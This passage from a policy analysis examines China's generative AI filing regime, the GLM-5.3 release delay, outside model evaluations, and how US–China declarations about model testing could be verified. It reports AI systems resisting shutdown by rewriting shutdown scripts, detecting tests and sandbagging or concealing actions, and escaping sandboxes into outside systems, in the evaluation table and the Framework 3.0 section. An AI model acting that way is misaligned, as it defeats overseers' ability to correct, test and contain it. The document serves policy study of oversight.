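The 2025 standard doesn't require companies to test for frontier risks, so even an accurate dossier that officials had fully checked would contain little about them. The filing duty also begins only when a company wants to offer a service to the Chinese public, and by then a dangerous model may have existed for months.

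### A warning that disappeared from the standard

TC260-003, the 2024 technical document, told developers to pay attention to some long-term risks. A model might deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help someone create biological or chemical weapons. But as Bit Wise points out, the main text gave no further details. Lanting would have had no test or pass mark for these risks.

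The May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the warning, and the final text of April 2025 also omits it. *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the final standards as keeping the drafts' focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. TC260 may have removed the warning because companies have to show that they comply with the standard, and they cannot do so for a warning that has no test attached. However, TC260 could have added a test instead.

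The existing tests may still include some dangerous requests. The 31 risks include terrorism, violence and anything else the law prohibits, so a company or an official could write questions about nerve agents under one of these headings, though no known rule requires them to.

Such questions would also measure only what a model says, not what it can do. A question bank can detect a model that explains how to break into a bank's network, because the explanation is forbidden text. But a model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write a program to exploit it has a dangerous capability even if it refuses to discuss hacking. To measure this capability, testers have to give the model a computer, a target and time to work. The difference matters most for open weights, because someone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing while keeping its skills.

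### Models that don't reach the filing

Suppose a Beijing lab finishes training a very capable model in January. Its engineers use the model until March to write code and look for software flaws. In April the lab starts selling access to customers in Singapore, in May it publishes the weights, and in June it launches a chatbot for Chinese users. The June launch is the only step for which the Interim Measures clearly require a prior filing.

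From January to March the model is exempt as internal research and use. Serious accidents can happen at this stage. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents were being evaluated and were not serving the public. If the same thing happened at the Beijing lab in February, the CAC might have no file on the model. Thieves could also steal the weights during these months.

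The April sales don't require a filing either, since the customers are outside mainland China. They would probably also escape the export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 for 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the controls would not cover overseas access through websites, apps and APIs, even when the service runs on a controlled model. The lab could therefore sell foreign customers access to its most dangerous model without a filing or an export licence, as long as the weights stayed on its own servers in China.

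Publishing the weights in May is the hardest case to classify. The Interim Measures regulate services that provide generated content to the public, and weights on a download site don't generate anything until someone runs them. The CAC could argue that publication is part of a service, but no clause in the Measures settles the question. Most labs that publish weights also run a chatbot in China, so officials may have tested some version of the same model. But the approval is for the chatbot, and in this example the lab publishes the weights a month before it needs that approval.

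The state has recently begun to handle the publication of model weights through export law. The same account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use. This process differs from the local registration of applications that call a filed model. The government should at least learn from it which company is releasing which model, but there is no sign so far that officials test a model before they accept an export registration.

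Graham Webster, the editor of DigiChina, has no doubt that Beijing could use the law or other means to stop a company from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This inference is fair if somebody in government examined the risk, but officials who had never considered it would also have allowed the releases.

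### Who held back GLM-5.3

The best-documented case of a Chinese model delayed because of its capabilities is GLM-5.3, which Beijing's Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) launched in mid-August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Paying customers could use the online version in the meantime.

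Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, it scored 84.5%, slightly above the best American models in Z.ai's own comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not intended such a large jump in the model's ability to turn flaws into attacks.

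By all accounts the company made the decision itself. It also carried out the evaluation, together with selected security partners who received access in controlled environments. The reports don't name these partners or mention any Chinese authority. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. If officials routinely examined weights for cyber risk, earlier delays would probably have become known, though companies might have given other reasons for them.

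The public record shows a voluntary pause at one company. Officials may have been involved privately, perhaps by asking for the delay or by being among the security partners, but a foreign government couldn't assume this from the record.

The pause was also short, and Z.ai did not publicly say what result would have led it to withhold the weights permanently. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Z.ai already planned at launch to release the weights after two weeks. By 22 October anyone could download the model, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after that release.

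GLM-5.3 also shows a problem with letting companies decide which of their updates are "material". TechNode reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes the gains to further training. A company that assessed such an update against the 31 risks might reasonably conclude that little had changed, even though the ExploitBench score had more than doubled.

DeepSeek has since written a procedure for such decisions. Its policy of 3 December 2026, as summarised in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), requires separate approvals for putting a model online and publishing its weights. Before any open release, DeepSeek will retest the model without the filters that protect its online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

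DeepSeek will then place the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk:

- A model weaker than the strongest downloadable model can be published under standard procedures.
- A model that matches or beats the strongest downloadable model, but not the leading closed ones, needs extra safeguards, tests without filters and the approval of the company's ethics committee.
- A model at or above the level of the leading closed models can be published only if an analysis documents a safety margin below critical thresholds. The committee must approve this too.

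The policy covers several things that the filing leaves out, but DeepSeek applies it to itself. The committee is internal, the judgments rest on expert opinion instead of fixed numbers, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. The lowest tier also depends on what competitors do. If Moonshot published a model that could write working attacks, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would qualify for the standard procedure. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that this one release would then add little danger, but the rule lets the least careful company set the limit for every company that uses it.

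### What outside testers found

In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, the most detailed outside test of a recent Chinese model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. The table shows its main results alongside two other evaluations. The figures for Kimi K3 come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and those for the DeepSeek model from ChinaTechNews.

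| Tester | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks in developing an attack, without an openly malicious purpose | Refused none |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biological questions | Answered more often than the US models tested, less often than other Chinese models |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Building attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser | Scored 21.4%; three US models scored 38.1% to 57.2% |
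| US and British AI institutes, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 41 tasks from the same benchmark | Achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, in none; the strongest closed models averaged 20 |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | A DeepSeek model | A scenario in which the model faced being shut down | Tried to rewrite the shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and 12% with them |

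GLM-5.2 refused most requests that sounded criminal but none of the ten technical tasks. A question bank would have tested only the first kind of request, and the model would have scored well. Ten tasks is a small sample, so the true refusal rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, but even at that rate the model would do most of them.

The test shows that a company subject to the filing system can publish a model that helps develop attacks without refusing. It doesn't show that the filing caused the pattern. Developers elsewhere also train models to refuse suspicious questions, and security specialists have good reasons to build test attacks on software they are trying to protect. Nor does it show that Chinese officials approved the behaviour. Z.ai presumably has a filing for its Chinese chatbot, but the public list doesn't identify versions, so outsiders can't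 tell whether officials tested GLM-5.2. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own online service could give different results, particularly on safeguards.

CAISI published findings favorable to Z.ai, even though it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI and might be suspected of looking for faults. None of the publicly known attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2 when the model was working as an agent, and CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release. Z.ai later reported a score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which is fairly close to CAISI's 21.4% given that the two ran the test separately. Chinese officials could check a company's claims the same way, by running tests themselves instead of relying on its dossier.

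Kimi K3's result offers less lasting reassurance because the model failed for lack of capability. The US and British testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to a passage Webster quotes. A more capable successor with the same safeguards might succeed. A month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

The DeepSeek result shows how much a test can depend on whether the tester's account is filtered. An official who ran Concordia AI's scenario ten times through the filtered service would have a 28% chance of never seeing the model interfere with its shutdown (0.88^10). Without the filters, that chance would be about 0.6% (0.6^10). Guangdong's request for unfiltered accounts would therefore be very useful if its officials ran this kind of test, but the standard does not include one, and no description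 of the official testing mentions one.

Concordia AI has measured these risks regularly since 2025. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which introduced the platform, calls it the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. According to the archive of its *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

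These trends cover both Chinese and foreign models, so they don't measure the effect of the filing. But they show that testers in China know how to look for frontier risks. Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, as the SemiAnalysis count in China Economic Review showed, so outside tests like these are often the only public evidence.

### What else China has

On 14 September 2026, TC260 published a much fuller account of frontier risks than the one it had removed from the standard. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Other models in these reports detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of isolated environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 also warns of AI that improves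 itself faster than people can predict or control.

Two of these warnings apply to the CAC's procedure. If a model can recognise a test, good answers through a test account are weaker evidence of how it will behave after launch. TC260 also notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. A correction that officials demand before approval may therefore not last once the weights are published.

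Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote the framework under the guidance of the CAC, whose data and technology support centre took part. The CAC is therefore very likely aware of frontier risks. However, the framework doesn't bind companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they manage AI products.

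TC260 has also written a guideline for responding to AI emergencies, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. It covers harmful content, data leaks or tampering, and cyberattacks on AI systems, and sorts incidents into four levels by the importance of what they affect, the business loss and the harm to society. It doesn't explicitly address frontier risks. It lists an AI sharing hacking techniques as an example of a content problem, which is consistent with the filing process, where a model is assessed as a source of forbidden text.

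In July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry (MIIT) began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will cover 31 risks in five categories. The 2025 standard has the same numbers, so the centre probably reused its list. The testing methods will be tougher and will include automated stress tests and attempts to get around safeguards. This could correct a weakness in the question banks, but a harder test of the same 31 risks would still not measure whether a model can build a weapon or resist shutdown.

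Paul Triolo, who contributed to an Asia Society report on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institution with government support, perhaps the most technically capable evaluator of frontier models in China. The report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), explains that a thorough evaluation needs versions of the model saved during training, data on its internal activity and knowledge of its architecture. The laboratory trains large models itself, so its engineers know how to use such material. It also runs OpenCompass, an evaluation system with hundreds of benchmarks.

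But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has a legal right to test other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. It would also be judging its competitors, which is awkward. So far it seems to influence companies through persuasion. DeepSeek's new policy, for example, refers to red lines from a risk management framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI.

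The table compares these efforts with the proposed export controls.

| Effort | Does it cover frontier risks? | Is it binding? | Does it give officials access to models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Yes, including loss of control and autonomous cyberattacks | No | No, since a voluntary document can't oblige a company to open its model |
| Emergency response guideline | Not explicitly | No | No known right of access |
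| MIIT benchmark | Apparently only where they overlap with the 31 risks | No sign that companies must take part | No known right of access |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations | Partly; research covers agents and advanced AI | No | No evident legal right to unreleased models |
| Proposed export controls | Partly; they cover malicious code and the discovery of software flaws | The final list is pending, but specified exports already need registration | No sign of testing |

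Nothing in the table gives officials a known right to run dangerous-capability tests on an unreleased model. Article 19 of the Interim Measures grants a stronger inspection power, but it applies to providers of services that the Measures cover, so a lab could object if officials invoked it for a model that no member of the public had used.

### Could officials extend the filing?

Observers disagree about how easily China could use the filing against frontier risks. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) takes the optimistic view that the mechanism already exists. Mythos is the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments earlier that year. The optimistic view has merit because Chinese officials already control launches and choose their own questions, and Article 17 doesn't say what a security assessment must contain. The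 CAC could probably add questions about pathogens and cyberattacks within a month without a new law.

The extra work would be manageable too, because very few of the 1,245 filed services are likely to contain a model near the frontier. The nine developers in the SemiAnalysis count together released about 150 models a year, and only some of these could have been their developer's most capable at the time. The CAC could give each of those a week of specialist testing and keep the existing procedure for other services, such as Lanting's holiday planner.

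The test questions would be the easiest part to prepare, though. A test like CAISI's requires an isolated computer network, security specialists and enough advanced chips to run the model. Testing what a model can do with its safeguards removed also requires its weights. The CAC could borrow expertise from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or hire contractors, but it would also have to start asking companies for weights.

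Testing models earlier would be even harder. Better tests at public launch wouldn't prevent an accident in the lab or a sale to Singapore. To cover internal use, the government would have to change the research exemption, which it included partly to avoid slowing Chinese companies down. The export rules might be a simpler way to control open weights, if the commerce ministry required a safety test for registration.

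The pessimistic view is that regulators are mainly interested in security and control of information. Alvin Wang Graylin, Triolo's co-author, reported from Shanghai that contacts close to the regulators described "safety" in practice in those terms, with comparatively little attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Graylin also found that frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* similarly describes people in the industry as mainly occupied with chip restrictions, filings and content compliance.

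These are impressions from private conversations, and Triolo came back from the same conference more hopeful. Triolo thought Xi's speech there was groundbreaking on safety and that the traditional focus on public order was beginning to change. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called the speech Xi's first known warning specifically about losing control of AI, but did not think it clearly showed concern about the alignment problems that worry safety researchers abroad. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more capability testing before release, while Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

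The evidence since July favours Triolo on awareness and Graylin on practice. The CAC has guided a framework that describes models deceiving their testers, and Concordia AI reported in September that the regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks. But no published change to the filing requires a company to test for either. The July benchmark is particularly strong evidence for Graylin's view because MIIT's centre was starting afresh when the dangers of Mythos were already in the news, and still seems to have chosen the old list.

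The government may also be waiting on purpose. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies, whose models are thought to be about six months ahead, would probably encounter extraordinary dangers first, giving Beijing time to block a Chinese release. This plan is sensible if the American lead holds in every field and officials know what Chinese labs have built. The first condition is doubtful because GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding software flaws. For the second, the CAC would need to learn about models before their developers decide to launch them, and the filing doesn't require developers to report models that early.

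## What the filing could support in a declaration to another government

In September 2026, China and the United States opened a new official dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects it to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. The generative AI filing is the only known procedure in which Chinese officials routinely test models before launch, so Beijing could well cite it as evidence.

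### What the two governments have agreed

The new AI dialogue began in trade negotiations that Chinese and American teams held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. An official of China's Commerce Ministry, whose account Wallstreetcn reprinted, said the teams had set up the dialogue, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and had held its first session. They had also agreed to hold another by the end of November and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xi visited Trump in Washington that week, and both governments announced the dialogue and the channel when the visit ended.

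The two announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while China's State Council kept "AI". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House didn't explain what would count as an incident. American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

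The agreement on military crises was more formal. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. No similar document on AI is publicly known.

Bessent gave the most detail about testing in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the Chinese announcements mention only an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

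Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted a week later that neither side had explained how this would work. The filing can't support this pledge, because it covers services for the public and not weapons.

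| Item | Status in early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the new AI dialogue | Held during the trade talks of 20–23 September | Chinese Commerce Ministry |
| Second round | Due in November; no public readout has come to light | Both governments' September announcements |
| Incident channel | Agreed; no public sign that it is working yet | Both governments' September announcements |
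| Exchange of testing methods | Expected; no published agreement | Bessent's speech |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, according to Washington | Bessent's interview; Xi's public remarks were more general |

The second round may have taken place unannounced, or the governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the next exchange. Bessent and He also held a video call with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on 6 November. The Chinese account of that call, in 曹 (2026), *Stellvertretender Ministerpräsident Chinas führt Videokonferenz mit US-Finanzminister und Handelsbeauftragten*, mentions trade and the leaders' earlier agreements but not AI.

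So far, neither government has publicly promised to make declarations about its companies' models. If they did, the Chinese side would face an immediate practical problem, because He runs the dialogue through the trade mechanism, while the CAC holds the filings and has no publicly reported role in the talks.

### Five specimen declarations

The five statements below are invented, but each concerns something that a foreign government might reasonably want to know.

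| Declaration | Does the filing yield evidence? | Who holds the evidence? | Could a foreign government check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All public chatbots in China have passed content review." | Yes for filed services, but not for those that skipped the procedure | The CAC, its provincial offices and the companies | Partly: it can consult the public list and try the services |
| "This model was tested for help with biological weapons before release." | Not reliably, since no known rule requires such a test | The developer, and the CAC if its officials asked such questions | It could test the model now if it had access, but not confirm the earlier test |
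| "No training run above this size went unreported." | Hardly any | Developers and the owners of the computers they used | Not from the filing; outside signs would be indirect |
| "An incident occurred and was contained." | Only background on the model and its operator, if the model was filed | The developer, any victims and any authority they told | Only effects that it can see itself |
| "This company's safeguards are as it reported." | Yes for safeguards that officials tried, little for internal practices | The company and the CAC | Not without the company's report |

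The statement about chatbots is closest to what the CAC designed the filing to establish, but the word "all" makes it too strong. Officials acted against thousands of AI products in their 2026 campaign, so some public services have evidently avoided the procedure. A single unfiled chatbot would make the declaration false, and an embassy employee might find one in an afternoon by checking the chatbots available on a phone against the public lists.

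Beijing would do better to declare that 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October. To make a claim about the whole market, officials could draw 300 public chatbots at random and check whether each has a filing or registration. If all 300 do, officials could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of public chatbots lack one. But this would mostly reassure a government worried about what Chinese chatbots say about Xi Jinping, and Washington has other concerns.

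A declaration about biological weapons would interest Washington more but would be much harder to support. Asking a published model biological questions, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, is a good way to learn what the model does, but it can't show whether anyone in China asked similar questions before its release.

The declaration could also be true but worthless, because "tested" and "release" are both vague. A model would count as "tested" if one official had asked it one question about anthrax. A lab could first test a model after selling access abroad and publishing the weights, and still claim to have tested it before release, meaning the release of its Chinese chatbot. To be useful, the declaration would have to give the date, the version, the kind and number of tests, whether the filters were on, and the result. DeepSeek's new policy on open releases should produce such records, but they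 will belong to DeepSeek.

The declaration about training runs claims that something did not happen, so its author needs to know about every large run in the country. The filing tells officials about some of them after the fact. Companies must report the size of their training data, and a common rule of thumb puts the computation for a training run at

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. If a company told the CAC that its model used 40 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, officials could estimate the run at about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. This estimate leaves out later training by trial and error, which can greatly change what a model can do. It also covers only models that reach a filing.

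Some training runs may take place outside China. According to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A country hosting such a data centre might know more about a Chinese company's run there than Beijing does. The filing rules also set no size above which a company must report a run, so Beijing could truthfully, if legalistically, say that no company had failed to report a run it was required to report.

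If a government declares that an incident occurred and was contained, the admission that it occurred is more credible than the assurance that it was contained. A government has little reason to invent an accident at one of its leading labs, but much to gain from claiming that the accident is over. To support the claim of containment, it would need the company's logs, a list of the machines that the model reached and some reason to think that no copy of the weights had left the company. A filing contains none of these. Article 14 of the Interim Measures does require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, but this requirement applies more clearly to a chatbot that praises terrorism than to an agent that breaks into another company's servers.

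The filing could still help a little. If a filed service caused trouble abroad, the CAC would know which company ran it and which engineer to call, but it might know nothing about a model that escaped from an internal test.

But an alert can be useful without proof. If Beijing warned American hospitals about an escaped agent, they would lose some time checking their systems if the warning was mistaken, but it could prevent serious harm if it was right. The incident channel could therefore start working before the two governments can verify each other's claims. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues in its full title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", which is a good reason to begin with alerts.

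The filing is more helpful for a declaration about safeguards. Officials have the company's self-assessment and can use its test accounts to see whether the promised filters work. AppInChina's example of a safeguard missing from the test version suggests that officials sometimes catch differences between what a company promised and what it built. A foreign government sees only the public service. It can find out whether a chatbot refuses questions about nerve agents, but it would need the relevant part of the dossier to check whether the company had reported that exact safeguard. Test accounts also can't show whether the company prevents its own engineers from copying the weights.

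### Why Washington might not believe a true statement

Suppose the CAC has tested a model thoroughly, found it safe and truthfully said so. How much Washington learns from that statement depends on what Beijing would have said if the model were dangerous.

Suppose half the models in a group are dangerous. Beijing would declare 95% of the safe models safe, but also 80% of the dangerous ones, either because it missed the danger or because it preferred to hide it. A declaration would then raise Washington's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to only about 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). If Beijing would declare only 10% of the dangerous models safe, a declaration would raise that confidence to about 90%. These figures are invented, but outsiders have no good way to estimate the real ones because the CAC publishes neither its tests nor its refusals.

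Washington has reasons to assume something closer to the first case. The CAC is a Party office as well as a state regulator, so no institution separates its technical findings from the Party's political interests. It also approves the models, so if it told a foreign government that an approved model was dangerous, it would be admitting its own mistake. And Beijing wants Chinese companies to sell AI around the world, which is easier if foreign customers think the models are safe.

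American officials have interests too. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government competing this hard has reasons to doubt good news about its rival's products. Beijing could doubt American declarations based on CAISI's tests for the same reason, since CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. Any arrangement would have to work even though each side suspects the other of arguing for its own companies.

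#### Evidence that Beijing may not want to share

Law and self-interest both make it difficult for Chinese officials to support a declaration by handing over the test records. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires the people who assess or inspect AI services to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. This doesn't forbid all sharing, since the article prohibits disclosure and *unlawful* provision to others. But a CAC official who sent a company's dossier to Washington without clear permission from superiors would take a considerable personal risk.

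The contents are sensitive in different ways. A list of blocked keywords shows what the Party fears people will discuss. Details of a model's architecture could help American competitors. Records of good tests of a model's biological weapons and cyber capabilities might contain dangerous answers or describe unpatched software flaws, respectively. Washington would hesitate to share its own best tests for the same reasons.

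Export rules could make it much easier for foreign testers to query a Chinese model online than to inspect its weights. If China's final rules restrict exports of models but not online access from abroad, as proposed, a Chinese lab might need a licence to send an unreleased model's weights to American testers but not to let them query it over the internet. The testers would then get only black-box access, perhaps with the filters turned off. They could check many statements about the model's outputs, but they would have to trust the lab about which model they were testing.

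#### The advantage of a powerful state

Some of what makes Beijing less believable also helps it keep promises. The CAC can force AI products off the market, as it did in its 2026 campaign, and Webster thinks Beijing could also stop a company from publishing its weights. If Xi agreed with Trump that Chinese labs would delay certain releases, the labs would probably comply without a long fight in parliament or the courts. An American president might find it harder to keep the same promise.

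This is a good argument for trusting Beijing's commitments about future conduct, especially when foreigners can see a violation. If Beijing promised that no Chinese lab would publish the weights of a model above an agreed level of hacking ability, American testers could download the next model and measure it without having to trust the CAC.

The argument is much weaker for facts that outsiders cannot observe. A company that depends on the CAC for its licence to operate is unlikely to contradict the CAC's account of a training run or an accident. Beijing could also use the power that lets it enforce an agreement to hide a violation. For now, its promises of visible conduct, such as withholding weights, would be more credible than its assurances about what happened inside a lab.

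### What nuclear inspectors do differently

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A country that accepts full nuclear safeguards keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the agency. Under its model agreement from the early 1970s, the agency must check these reports with independent measurements and observations. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the country's reports, count and weigh material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

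North Korea's 1992 plutonium declaration shows why the measurements matter. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams in a single operation in 1990, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium on several occasions. The inspectors could contradict the declaration because they had physical evidence that did not depend on North Korea's own account.

The filing resembles the accounts a country keeps of its own nuclear material. Companies report to the CAC, which stores the reports and checks some of them. But no outside inspector like the IAEA can choose an entry and compare it with the actual model.

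Such an outsider wouldn't have to check every dossier. The nine Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis studied release about 150 models a year. Suppose ten of 150 dossiers contained a false statement that a thorough check would reveal. Inspectors who checked 20 dossiers at random would have about a 77% chance of finding at least one of the ten. They would need to choose the 20 themselves, because the CAC could leave out those with false statements.

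The comparison with nuclear material fails in several ways. Plutonium is hard to make, and any that is missing must have gone somewhere. A model's weights are a file, which an engineer can copy without moving or changing the original. Inspectors could therefore verify every declared copy without learning whether undeclared copies exist.

Measurement is also less certain than for plutonium, whose weight does not depend on who handles it. A model can become much better at hacking when its user provides better software tools, more time or some extra training, so a finding that it failed to build a working attack always depends partly on how hard the testers tried. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, as TC260 warned in its Framework 3.0.

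AI training chips are more like nuclear material than models are, because they are physical, expensive, hard to make and countable. A safeguards approach therefore suits the declaration about large training runs better than the one about biological weapons, although the filing currently provides less evidence for the training-run declaration.

Nuclear inspectors have also missed things that governments did not declare. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The IAEA later wrote an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and many countries have accepted it. An AI agreement that covered only filed models would likewise miss models that were never filed.

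No AI agency exists to carry out inspections, and China and the United States disagree about whether to build global institutions of this kind. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen much the same, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

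A direct arrangement between the two countries is therefore more likely than an IAEA for AI. The New START treaty is one precedent. It allowed the United States and Russia to each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year without an international agency. China has less experience of intrusive inspection because it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA can inspect only the civilian facilities it volunteers.

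### What would make the filing usable

Bessent's proposal to exchange testing methods is a modest place to start. The two governments would only have to explain how they decide that a model is too good at hacking or too helpful to someone making a pathogen, without showing each other any models. The CAC might have little to say about this at first, because the published requirements don't include tests for either. But the exchange could expose this gap before anyone relied on a declaration.

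#### Agreed tests with repeatable results

The next step would be a test that both countries accept. Such a test looks easier to agree on in cybersecurity than in biology because the two sides already use some of the same test material. CAISI and Z.ai got similar scores when they separately tested GLM-5.2 on the same browser flaws, which suggests that rivals can measure the same ability and roughly agree.

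The two governments would need to agree in advance on the test conditions, such as which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and whether its filters are on. They would also need enough requests to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose Chinese officials report that a model refused 95 of 100 requests for help with a pathogen, and American testers with 100 similar requests get 88 refusals. Chance could explain the seven-point difference, because its standard error is about 3.9 points. With 400 requests on each side and the same refusal rates, the standard error would fall to about two points, and chance would be a poor explanation.

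If both governments know the test questions, companies may get to see them and train their models to pass, but if only the Chinese government knows them, the US government can't judge the test. Each government could write half of the question bank and keep its half sealed until the day of the test. For biology, specialists could replace dangerous questions with harmless ones that require similar skills, so that neither government teaches the other something dangerous.

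#### Records that identify the model

A test result is of little use if nobody can tell which model produced it. The CAC could require each company to record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file, when officials test a model and again whenever the company changes the public version. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, so Beijing could give it to Washington without handing over the model. If the developer later published the weights, anyone could compute the code and check whether officials had tested the same file.

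Even harmless changes alter the fingerprint. For example, companies often run a compressed copy of a model to save money, and that copy would have a different fingerprint. The record would therefore need to list related versions and explain how the company made each from the last. It would also have to cover the filters, because turning one off can make a chatbot more dangerous without changing the weights.

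The CAC could use the same method for test reports by sending Washington the fingerprint of a sealed report on the day of the test. If the two governments later disagreed about the model, Beijing could open the report and Washington could confirm that nobody had changed it since. This would stop officials from making the report look better after an accident, but it wouldn't prove that the report was honest when the CAC sealed it.

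#### Testing together

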